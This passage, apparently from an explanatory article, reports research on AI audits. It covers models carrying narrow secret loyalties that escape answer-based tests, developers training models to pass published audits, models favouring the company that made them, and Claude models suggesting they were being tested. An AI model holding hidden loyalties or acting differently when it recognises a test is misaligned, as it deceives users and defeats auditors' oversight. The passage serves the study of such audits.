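Testing answers instead of reading traces avoids part of this problem, but it has limits too. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), as its title indicates, concerns loyalties narrow enough to escape tests of a model's answers. Rager and colleagues say that publishing an audit method lets developers train their models to pass it, although they think public awareness is worth that risk. Auditors could reduce the risk by keeping some questions private.

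Better test results can also be ambiguous. At each of the four companies whose models favoured their maker, Finke and Casper found the least favouritism in the newest and most capable model, though two Grok models were nearly tied. Companies may be getting better at removing the bias. But newer models may be better at recognizing a test, and Finke and Casper found at least 23 responses in which Claude models suggested they were being tested. Finke and Casper also acknowledge that the pattern could be a coincidence.

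They recommend that companies train their models to disclose the conflict of interest when someone asks about the company that made them, as two Claude models occasionally did. Users would then see the warning in the answer without having to open the reasoning, though this wouldn't remove the bias.
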